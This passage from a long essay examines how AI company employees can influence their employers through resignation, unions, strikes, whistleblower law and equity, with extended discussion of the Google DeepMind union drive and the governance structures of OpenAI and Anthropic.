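Turner replies that an insider with influence faces the same crisis as a board, but with less transparency and with shares and friendships to lose. Hassabis held his position of influence throughout the Pentagon negotiations, but the contract contained no binding limits on weapons or surveillance. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but would have expected someone in such a valuable position to achieve more.

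The contract is a fair test of influence over Google's most important decisions, but an unusually hard one given what had happened to Anthropic. Turner describes a smaller case that turned out differently. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had succeeded. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If the review was the real reason, people inside Google stopped a weapons project that year without a petition or a resignation.

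Staying also gives people information that outsiders lack. Korbak and colleagues argue that safety staff see risks before anyone else and that outside experts depend on close contact with those staff. Even after losing their jobs, they urged their former colleagues to hold OpenAI to its mission and did not ask them to resign.

The effect of a resignation depends largely on the person's job. When an engineer who makes models more capable leaves, the company loses useful labour, at least until it finds a replacement. If only safety researchers followed Bengio's advice, a company would keep the engineers and lose the people who check their work. It would also have little reason to change course to keep those researchers, because people who believe that no safety-minded person should work there are not offering to stay in return for a concession.

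People who leave can speak more freely. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. But independent researchers may still stay silent. Turner writes that in February 2026 he asked Bengio for a public statement that might sway DeepMind's staff against unrestricted military contracts, and that Bengio's office declined without explanation. Turner suspects that many prominent researchers kept quiet that spring because they feared the Trump administration, a fear that resigning from an AI company would not remove.

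## Unions and the law on collective action by AI staff

The Google employees who petitioned over Project Maven won a written policy in 2018, but they could not stop the company from dropping the policy's main promises in 2025. A recognised union would have put them in a stronger position. Recognition makes a union the staff's official representative, and managers must bargain with it, whereas they can ignore a petition. An employer may recognise a union voluntarily or because a public body orders it to. A union also keeps its officials, funds and membership list after a dispute ends, so staff don't have to organise all over again if the company reverses its decision.

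By law, employers in the United States and Britain may not dismiss someone for joining a union. American union contracts also usually allow dismissal only for "just cause", while a company can dismiss most other American employees for almost any reason.

Unions can also call strikes. Because strikers plan to return, a strike can pressure a board even when no rival has computers to spare. But its legal protection depends on what the strikers want.

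### What American employers must discuss

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private employees in the United States. Section 8(d) requires an employer and a recognised union to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", but it does not require either side to accept a proposal or make a concession. They may discuss other subjects if both are willing. Under the Supreme Court's 1958 Borg-Warner decision, however, neither may make agreement on those subjects a condition of signing a contract.

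In First National Maintenance (1981), a cleaning company had ended an unprofitable contract with a nursing home and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on the cleaners, such as severance pay, but not over the decision to end the contract. It also listed advertising, financing and "product type and design" among decisions that affect employment only indirectly.

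Decisions to train a model, release it or sell it to an army look much more like choices of product or customer than conditions of employment. If the eighty engineers at Larkfield formed a union, the board would have no duty even to discuss its six months of safety tests with them.

A union can address company strategy indirectly by bargaining over its members' own jobs. It could propose that engineers who decline weapons work face no discipline, or that those who resign over a broken safety promise keep their unvested shares. Employers must normally bargain over discipline and pay, though a company might argue that such clauses were really an attempt to run the business. If it lost that argument, it would have to bargain over the proposal but could still refuse it.

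### Who has the right to organise

The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors from its protections. Section 2(11) lists twelve powers, including hiring, promoting, disciplining and assigning work to other employees. Anyone who holds even one of these powers and uses independent judgement in exercising it for the employer is a supervisor.

An employee's job title doesn't determine whether the Act covers them. A senior researcher who advises four colleagues may still qualify for a union if someone else assigns the colleagues' work and is accountable for it. But the Act would almost certainly not have covered Mira Murati and Jakub Pachocki, who did much to strengthen the 2023 revolt at OpenAI.

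The courts also exclude "managerial" employees, who help make an employer's policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that Yeshiva University did not have to bargain with its professors' union, because the professors effectively decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. By the same reasoning, AI researchers who won real authority over their company's policies might lose their legal right to bargain through a union.

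### When protest is safe

Employees have some protection even without a union. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act covers people who act together for "mutual aid or protection", and in 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. They had no union, and they were plainly protesting their own working conditions.

Protests about an employer's product are much riskier. In 1953 the Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. An engineer who objects to a surveillance contract because it may harm strangers is in a similar position. The engineer would have a better claim if the protest were about being made to do the work, or about the company punishing colleagues who refused.

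OpenAI's staff would probably have had a weak claim to legal protection in 2023, since choosing a chief executive is ordinarily up to the company. They had little need for that protection, because the board could not have dismissed 97% of the company's employees for signing a letter.

Strikers also risk being permanently replaced, which the Supreme Court allowed in Mackay Radio (1938). Replaced strikers remain employees and have a claim on later vacancies, but they may wait a long time for one. An employer must give strikers their jobs back if they struck because it had broken labour law, but it can dismiss them if they struck over something the Act does not protect.

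### Is a union worth having?

The LessWrong proposal for employees to agree in advance to resign cited these rules as reasons to seek an alternative to a union. Its writer doubted that safety counted as a term of employment, expected team leaders to be ineligible, and thought the threat of permanent replacement would deter strikes. Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer, largely disagreed, and the writer came to think that a union was possible.

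That more hopeful view has good grounds. Many engineers supervise nobody. A union contract can also provide severance pay, help with visas or vesting that continues during a strike, which would reduce several of the risks that make employees afraid to act. These are reasons to think that staff could form a union and get better terms, but they don't resolve the doubts about using one to set the company's direction, because First National Maintenance leaves most such decisions to management.

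Permanent replacement should worry key staff less than other employees. The law allows Larkfield to hire eighty new engineers during a strike, but the company would first have to find people who could do the work. Replacement would be a more serious danger to safety researchers whose absence did not delay a product.

Few American technology workers have tested any of this. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* describes Silicon Valley's white-collar employees as largely detached from organised labour. Google's American staff formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, but Alphabet does not recognise it for collective bargaining, according to WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*. The union has won agreements for some of Google's contractors.

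### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The first attempt to win union recognition at a leading AI company began in London. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, a DeepMind employee writes that much of the interest in unionizing arose after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. Several hundred employees signed a petition against the change, which the employee says Google ignored. Staff were also uneasy about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel.

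In spring 2026 Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon. Within about a week, DeepMind staff had asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU announced that 98% had voted in favour, but only its members at DeepMind had taken part (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The figure therefore shows almost nothing about what their colleagues wanted.

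In a letter on 19 May, Google refused to recognise the unions but agreed to talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the two sides then had 20 working days for talks, which they could agree to extend. If the talks failed, the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can order recognition.

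Google DeepMind staff applied to a UK arbitration body on 12 November to trigger a union ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, quotes a Communication Workers Union (CWU) official as complaining that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith throughout.

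Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200 employees in London. Both figures may be estimates, because the committee may have to decide the bargaining unit, the exact group the union would represent. At the Wikimedia Foundation, where the CWU's technology branch is also seeking recognition, the two sides could not agree on how to treat managers. The committee scheduled a hearing on that question alone, according to *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (Wiki Workers United, 2026).

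### How the ballot would work

Parliament has recently made union recognition easier to win. A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* explains that at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit must already belong to the union when it applies, but ministers may reduce this to as little as 2%. Since 6 April 2026, the union has not had to show that a majority would probably support it, according to the government's notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*.

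The committee can order recognition without a ballot if more than half of the unit are union members. Otherwise it can hold a ballot, which the union wins with a majority of the votes cast. Before April, the union also needed support from at least 40% of the whole unit.

The change could decide the result at DeepMind. The organisers told Steinhorn that they hoped more than half of the 1,200 staff would vote. If 601 did, 301 votes in favour would now be enough, but the old rule would have required 480. The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, and neither Steinhorn nor Bot Mutiny reported a date for it.

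A narrow win would require Google to bargain with the unions as representatives of all 1,200 people. It would not show that all 1,200, or even the 301, were ready to strike, so Google might start talks under little pressure to concede anything.

Once the committee accepts an application, it cannot accept another from the same union for much the same group of staff for three years, according to its guidance, *Statutory Recognition*. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable. If an application failed, they might not be able to try again until automation had made researchers replaceable.

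British law now also helps unions reach staff. Since 30 October, unions have had a right of access to workplaces, and employers that keep refusing face fines of up to £500,000. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a third union, Prospect, can now hold sessions in person and online for Google's more than 7,000 British employees. Google said it made its access agreement with Prospect "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

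Earlier protesters had no such right of access. Google could close the internal mailing lists that staff used to find one another, but it cannot lawfully keep every union out of the building. Access makes it easier for staff to act together without committing them to a particular demand. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI.

### A right to refuse work

DeepMind's organisers have demands beyond better pay, including an end to the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI, the return of the old weapons pledge, and an independent ethics body. They also want employees to be able to refuse projects on moral grounds, which CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) calls a "right of moral refusal".

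Employees told Steinhorn that Google argues the law lets them negotiate only over hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. In a less explicit public statement in May, Google said it had declined to bargain collectively "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

The statute mostly supports Google. Schedule A1 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines collective bargaining as negotiations over "pay, hours and holidays" unless the two sides agree, before or after recognition, to include other matters. A union can therefore lawfully negotiate a right to refuse military work, but only if Google is willing to discuss it.

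The committee could not require that discussion. If the two sides cannot agree on how to bargain, it can set a legally enforceable procedure, but only for the three standard subjects. Google would have to follow the procedure but would not have to accept any proposal. The American duty to bargain is broader on this point because it covers "other terms and conditions of employment", which would probably include discipline for refusing a task.

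Staff with a recognised union would not have had advance warning of the Pentagon contract either. A recognised British union can request information it needs for bargaining, but only on the subjects it bargains over, and the employer may withhold anything that would harm national security if disclosed.

A right of refusal, if Google agreed to one, could be more valuable than the policy that staff won in 2018. Google could withdraw that policy on its own, but it would ordinarily need employees' consent to remove a right from their contracts. In the threshold model, the right would also cut C, the cost of losing the job, to almost nothing, so people who would never have risked their salary might join in.

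If only a few employees refused, Google could give the work to someone else. The right to refuse would affect the company's direction only if so many employees used it that nobody who could do the work was left.

The right to refuse work is also hard to apply to general-purpose AI. The DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork points out that engineers can build a model without any military purpose and the company can then supply it for war. Someone who improves Gemini's reasoning may never receive a military task to refuse. If the right covered all work on Gemini, employees could use it to stop the model's development, but Google would be very unlikely to agree to that. A right limited to projects for armed forces would exclude most of the people whose work made those projects possible.

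### Research strikes

Nolan reported that the CWU has said its campaign may include "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. British unions do not need recognition to strike, so DeepMind's staff could in principle strike even if they lost the ballot on recognition. The union would first have to hold a strike ballot and give Google notice. The law generally prevents employers from dismissing people for taking part in an official strike that meets these conditions.

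The strike must also be about employment. In 1977 a union of BBC staff threatened to stop the broadcast of football's Cup Final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, so the union had no immunity from being sued. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested the answer might have been different if the union had asked for a contract clause allowing its members to decline such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

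The DeepMind unions are asking for a very similar clause. A strike for the right to refuse military work would therefore be more likely to be lawful than a strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract. But a judge in Britain's highest court later warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into an employment dispute just by demanding a new contract term. Google could argue that the clause was a pretext and that the real dispute was about its customers.

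Stopping work on one product while continuing with others carries its own risks. A British employer can tell staff that it will not accept partial work, and then pay them nothing. In the United States, employees who refuse some of their tasks while staying at work for pay generally lose the Act's protection.

A well-supported strike might still hurt Google badly. Everyone Steinhorn interviewed thought the London researchers would be hard to replace. One of them, Sofia Liguori, who Biddle reported had resigned over military contracts, said that AI companies "cannot afford strikes". But the interviewees support the union and have reason to sound confident, and Liguori added that no strike was close. Google also employs many Gemini researchers in the United States, who could continue the work unless they joined the strike. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan more modestly that staff had never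 had very direct leverage, and that they succeeded by making controversial projects too burdensome to be worth continuing.

### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects only those employees of the models' developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a "catastrophic risk". They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

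The definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an engineer could not rely on this part of the law to object to the Pentagon's lawful use of a model. Outside auditors are not among the listed recipients, so the law gives little help to employees dismissed for what they told a group such as METR.

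British whistleblowing law protects more workers and covers more subjects, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety, if the worker reasonably believes the report is in the public interest. An agreement between a worker and an employer cannot prevent such a report, so even Google's lifetime non-disparagement clause could not have prevented one. But workers who go to the press must meet stricter conditions, and the law does not protect a report about a lawful business contract just because staff find the contract immoral.

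In both places, employees have the legal power to report a concern but not to make the company act on it. Suppose a safety researcher at Larkfield tells the attorney general that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company may not punish the researcher for reporting this, but the researcher cannot order the company to withhold the model. If the attorney general finds no breach of the law and the directors are not persuaded, Larkfield can still release it.

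## Staff equity and which demands staff unite behind

In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the company reinstated its chief executive, whom its investors also wanted back. Google's staff petitioned the company in 2018 to give up military work. Staff can therefore push a company towards its public mission or away from it, depending on what enough of the key staff want. Many of them own shares in their employer, so the share price may influence what they want.

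### How pay in shares works

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, or in rights that work much like shares. An award normally *vests* over several years, meaning the employee comes to own it in stages by staying in the job. Under a common four-year schedule at American technology companies, a quarter of the shares vest on the first anniversary and the rest in monthly or quarterly instalments. Someone who resigns keeps the vested shares and usually forfeits the unvested ones.

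Shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no public market and the company usually restricts transfers. It may occasionally arrange for outside investors to buy employees' shares at an agreed price. The company decides when the sale happens, who can take part and how much they can sell, so an employee who is a millionaire on paper may still need the next sale to buy a house.

After a public listing, employees can sell vested shares on the stock exchange once any *lock-up* ends. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell for a set period after the listing. It applies even to holders who have left the company, whereas vesting depends on staying.

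### One engineer's choice

Suppose one of Larkfield's eighty engineers joined two years ago and received 40,000 shares that vest evenly over four years. Each share is worth $100, so she has $2 million in vested shares and will get another $2 million if she stays two more years. Her salary would be the same anywhere. If all eighty engineers leave, Larkfield's share price falls to $20. The table shows what her shares, and any that a new employer gives her, would be worth.

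| | She stays | She leaves, and nobody replaces her unvested shares | She leaves, and a new employer replaces them at the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues stay | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Her colleagues leave | $0.8 million | $0.4 million | $2.4 million |

If no new employer replaces her unvested shares, she does better by staying, by $2 million if everyone else stays and by $400,000 if everyone else leaves. If a new employer does replace them, she loses nothing by leaving alone, and if the others leave, she is $1.6 million better off going with them than staying.

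Even then, she would prefer the board to give in. Carrying out the threat would leave her with $2.4 million instead of $4 million, because her vested shares would lose most of their value. The whole group would be indifferent between the two outcomes only if the new employer made up that loss too.

Her shares also affect which demands she will support. If Larkfield's six months of safety tests would lower the share price by 10%, she gains $400,000 when the engineers get the board to drop them. If the engineers were instead demanding the tests against the board's wishes, winning would cost her $400,000. Because her vesting schedule and job offer would be the same, threatening to leave would put the same amount of her money at risk in either dispute, but she would have a financial reason to do it only in the first.

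### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded their missions against the wrong people. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who described how a listed company can lose its social commitments even if most of its shareholders value them. A bidder who plans to raise profits by dropping the commitments offers a high price for the shares. Each small shareholder accepts because one holding is unlikely to decide the outcome. Managers who fear such a bid drop the commitments before one arrives.

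The article moves the danger from shareholders to "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profit and whose work the company needs. Its argument has five steps:

1. Mission-bound AI companies limit the power of their investors.
2. They pay scarce staff and suppliers largely in equity, because young companies have little cash.
3. Equity gives those people a reason to prefer more profitable and riskier decisions.
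4. They can cripple the company by withdrawing, which ordinary shareholders cannot do.
5. The company's structure does not restrain them, so they push it towards profit.

OpenAI formally limited its investors in 2023. The nonprofit board owed them no duty to maximise profit, and they had agreed to cap their returns at up to 100 times their investment. For Microsoft's $13 billion, however, the highest cap would have been $1.3 trillion, so investors could still have had a strong profit motive.

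The largest AI companies are no longer short of cash, as they were when they were young. Mowshowitz, citing Anthropic's filing, says the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It could therefore pay new staff much more in cash.

The claim about risk is less secure than the claim about profit. According to the article, employees paid only a salary prefer a stable company, because they could lose their jobs if it failed and would not share in a great success. Shares give them part of the success, and AI developers can easily find other jobs after a failure. But an engineer with most of her savings in one company also has a lot to lose from a reckless launch that ruins it. Her shares give her a reason to oppose risks to the company, but much less reason to oppose risks that fall on strangers and never affect the share price, which are the risks a public mission is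 supposed to cover.

OpenAI's staff clearly had leverage in November 2023, when Microsoft offered them jobs. The argument also depends on staff using that leverage for profit, and the evidence from OpenAI on that point is ambiguous.

### The share sale of November 2023

When the board dismissed Altman, a pending sale of staff shares valued OpenAI at $86 billion, up from $29 billion earlier that year. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites reports that, after the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of purchases of employees' shares and considering writing their own OpenAI equity down to zero. With Altman back in charge, the sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion.

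Staff who cared only about money would therefore have wanted Altman back. On Monday, his reinstatement was the clearest way to save the share sale. Microsoft's job offer did not change that, because Microsoft did not publicly promise to match their compensation until Tuesday.

But people with different motives would have signed the same letter. Some admired Altman or trusted the managers who backed him. The board's failure to explain itself gave even employees with few shares a reason to distrust it. Others may have believed that OpenAI was the company most likely to develop AI well and that breaking it up would harm the mission. The article includes the caveat that outsiders "may never fully understand what happened at OpenAI".

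The few researchers who resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, put their unvested equity at risk. Loyalty is the simpler explanation, though they might have expected Altman to start a company and reward them there. For most of the staff, financial and other motives probably reinforced one another. Someone whose savings depend on OpenAI has a financial reason to believe that its success is good for the world, and might sincerely be unable to separate that belief from their own interest.

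### Demands that would cost staff money

Equity does not decide every employee's views, since some have pressed for restraint at their own expense. In September 2026, two months before Anthropic's listing, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company with a warning about AI. People who resign usually forfeit their unvested equity.

Large groups of employees have also asked for restraint, but mostly when it would cost them little money. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven risked displeasing their managers, but the contract was too small to noticeably affect Alphabet's share price. The people who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI might lose a great deal if governments slowed the industry, but they asked only for the means to slow it.

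There is no public case in which most of an AI company's key staff threatened to leave over a demand that would have substantially cut the value of their shares. This fits the superstakeholder argument, but there are other possible explanations. Employees disagree about how dangerous AI is, while almost everyone at OpenAI could agree that Altman should return. A rival also has little reason to offer jobs to people who want to build AI more slowly.

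OpenAI provides a rough comparison. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) describes how several prominent safety and policy staff resigned in May 2024, six months after the revolt. One was Jan Leike, co-lead of the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future superhuman AI under control. He said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and the company had reportedly not given his team the computing power it had promised. Colleagues who had united within days to save Altman's job did not threaten to leave over the team's computing power.

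Equity is only one possible reason. The broken promise affected one team, and nobody had offered the whole company other jobs. The workforce was also changing. Goldman reports that OpenAI had hired hundreds of people since late 2022, often from product, sales and marketing backgrounds, while many earlier employees had come from AI research or safety. Hiring can change what staff will unite behind even if the company pays everyone the same way.

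### What would tell the motives apart

The order in which employees signed the 2023 letter would be more useful evidence than a comparison of signers with non-signers, since only about two dozen people did not sign. If employees with large holdings signed early and equally senior colleagues with few shares waited, that would suggest money mattered. Late signatures are poor evidence, because many late signers were probably following their colleagues.

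Private messages from the first hours, before employees heard that buyers were pulling out, could help show whether loyalty or money motivated them. Anger about Altman's treatment that early would suggest loyalty. If support surged after news about the sale, that would suggest a financial motive.

The board could have tested whether money was the staff's main motive by finding a buyer who would complete the sale at $86 billion with Emmett Shear as chief executive. If the staff had still insisted on Altman, money could not have been their main reason. Probably no buyer would have agreed, but a board in a future dispute could try something similar by guaranteeing employees' shares against loss. If the coalition then broke up, the board would know that fear of financial loss had held it together, and might also win the dispute.

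### Paying staff for something other than profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests changing employees' incentives by awarding them performance share units, which typically turn into a variable number of shares after three years. Employees would receive more shares if the company met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it did not.

Whoever measured safety would then control a large part of everyone's pay. The article argues for an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust, because a board that had drifted from its mission could set easy targets. It cites research which found that executives almost always meet the environmental and social goals tied to their pay. Timing is harder to fix, because the dangers of a researcher's work may appear ten years later, long after the shares have vested, and few recruits would accept a ten-year vesting period.

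A company could also pay staff more in cash, which it might raise through unusual bonds. The company would not have to repay one type if it met its social goals. Another would pay low interest but convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. Both need lenders who will accept lower returns for the sake of the mission, and according to the article, there are probably too few of them to fund an AI company.

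Anthropic, with its $131 billion, could pay cash bonuses over four years without such lenders. The bonuses would keep employees at the company just as unvested shares do, without tying their wealth to the share price. But they would not offer the chance of a very large gain, which many recruits value highly.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Unvested equity discourages people from leaving, and until 2024 OpenAI's agreements could make vested equity do the same. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up most of his family's wealth.

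Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents he had signed, which gave OpenAI broad powers to take back former employees' equity or keep them out of share sales. Within days OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

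The power to exclude people from share sales mattered almost as much as the power to cancel their equity. Former employees of a private company may have no other way to sell their shares, which gives them a reason not to antagonize it. The terms also discouraged people who resigned alone from explaining why in public, which is the main thing they can do after leaving.

These powers would have done much less against a united staff. Vox's documents dated from April 2023, so OpenAI formally had the powers during the revolt that November. But if nearly everyone had left, the equity it could threaten to cancel would have lost most of its value anyway. In the Larkfield example, taking back the engineer's vested shares would cost her $2 million if she left alone and only $400,000 if all eighty left together.

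### What a public listing changes

Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing, and its shares began trading on 18 November. About 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth a total of $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of $44 million each, but the total may include the seven co-founders. If it does, the average for everyone else falls to roughly $17 million, because each founder holds about 240 million shares and the offer price was $83. Most employees probably hold less than the average.

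The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the offer price, each would still keep about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their personal motive for profit, though someone who plans to give money away may still want more to give.

A listing will eventually make staff more independent. Employees who have sold their vested shares can afford to lose a salary, and they no longer need the company's permission to sell their equity. They also have less to lose if the company becomes more cautious. Palazzolo asks in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich staff will leave. If they retire one by one, the company will have a turnover problem but face no joint demand.

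Lock-ups postpone much of this independence. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found that current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, roughly a ninth of the reported $232 billion. The next release, which includes other holders' shares, is due on 15 December 2026. Several more follow by early February, and the rest come in stages over the next year.

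Until then, a revolt could cost its participants a lot of money. If Anthropic's staff threatened in December to leave, the share price could collapse before most of them could sell. Even without a revolt, the price fell from $111.50 at the first trade to $88.30 two days later. A year from now, staff could sell their vested shares before making the threat, although trading on undisclosed plans might break securities law.

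The listing also lets employees see from day to day what restraint costs them. If Anthropic delays a model and its shares fall by 10%, every employee can work out their personal loss that afternoon. In the days after Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, there was no public sign that staff had threatened to leave over it, even though most of their wealth was still in the company. This is evidence against the idea that staff who hold shares will resist any sacrifice of profit, but it is weak evidence because the delay was short and the chief executive had chosen it himself.

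OpenAI was still private when Anthropic's shares began trading, so its employees still depend on share sales that the company arranges and have a strong interest in a successful listing. In June 2026 Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI asked state attorneys general to change its 2025 agreement with them, should its structure make it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Such a request would test the superstakeholder argument better than the 2023 revolt did. Without a popular chief executive to rescue, staff would have to choose between a higher price for their shares and stronger protection for the mission.

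## Boards, trusts, founder control and staff seats tested against a walkout

Employees who act together, whatever their reason, need someone with formal control to give way. The company's structure determines who has that control and who can replace anyone who refuses.

A harder version of the Larkfield case makes the structures easier to compare. Larkfield now has 100 research staff. On Monday its directors order six months of safety tests before the company sells its new model. By Wednesday 80 of the staff have signed a letter demanding that the directors drop the tests. A rival with spare computers and a good model has offered all 80 jobs at matching pay, and the offer is open for one week. The other 20 can keep Larkfield's existing products running but cannot run the tests on their own.

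In an ordinary corporation, the directors can concede at once. If they refuse, stockholders who fear for their money can replace them with people who will concede. If nobody concedes and the eighty leave, Larkfield still owns the model and the computers. It can keep the model off the market but cannot test it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have mainly changed who can replace the directors. Neither structure gives the company any hold over the eighty.

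### A nonprofit parent: OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI's directors were about as well protected from investors as directors can be, because they sat on the board of a nonprofit and chose their own successors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the business under the nonprofit as a limited liability company in which Microsoft held 49%. The nonprofit, employees and other investors shared the remaining 51% through a holding company. A written notice advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

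If Larkfield had this structure, investors could not remove anybody, and only the directors could concede to the employees' demands. OpenAI's directors had the same protection and still took Altman back within five days.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to make its nonprofit a large shareholder that no longer controlled the business. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it announced the final structure on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the new OpenAI Group. Microsoft owned 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47%. The Foundation controls the company despite its minority stake because a special class of stock lets it appoint every director.

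Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. If votes match ownership, Microsoft has about 36% of those votes (27 of 74 percentage points), so the others cannot reach two-thirds without it. Employees trying to use this power would need Microsoft's help, as they did in 2023. Even then, the Foundation could immediately replace the removed directors with people who held the same views. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power is weak.

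The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that falls within the company's own risk limits. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. If Larkfield had such a committee, the eighty could persuade the directors to drop the tests, but the committee could still block the model's release without the help of any engineers.

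This is an improvement on 2023 for a board that wants to hold something back. It helps much less when a board wants to dismiss a chief executive or run a programme of tests, because the board needs staff to work under the new chief executive or carry out the tests.

The committee is also only partly separate from the company. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but all except one of the Foundation's directors joined that board, including Altman. Staff would therefore be pressuring mostly the same people. The Foundation also owns about a quarter of the company, so a mass departure could destroy much of the money it hopes to spend on charity. Fried and Reiter expect this stake to make the directors slightly less willing to sacrifice profit.

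### A trust: Anthropic

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not expect its Long-Term Benefit Trust to intervene in ordinary business. It wanted the trust to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has influence because it elects directors. It could initially elect one of five directors and gained a majority in stages, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by the trust's legal designers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trust now holds four of the board's seven seats. Its trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

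The trust cannot run the company or give the directors orders. Fried and Reiter, who studied the charter before Anthropic listed its shares, found that the trust could not veto a merger or a sale of major assets, and was only entitled to five days' notice of some such transactions. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Both accounts could be right if the trust stops decisions through the directors it elects. At Larkfield, trustees who wanted the tests to go ahead would have to rely on their four directors' votes, and replace any director who wavered.

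In October 2026 the trust's fourth board seat was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, lists three directors elected by the trust, two founders and one director elected by investors. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split three to three. Lichtenberg also counted only four trustees for the trust's five places. Trustees can usually take their time filling a vacancy, but in the week of a walkout they might struggle to find anyone willing to serve.

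Investors can also act against the trust itself through an *investor override*, which lets a large majority of stockholders end or change the guardians' role. Anthropic calls its version a "failsafe", while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". In its 2023 statement, Anthropic described the trust as an experiment that it might need to correct, so sufficiently large majorities of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majorities grow as the trust gains power, because the company expected to have more experience and more at stake by then.

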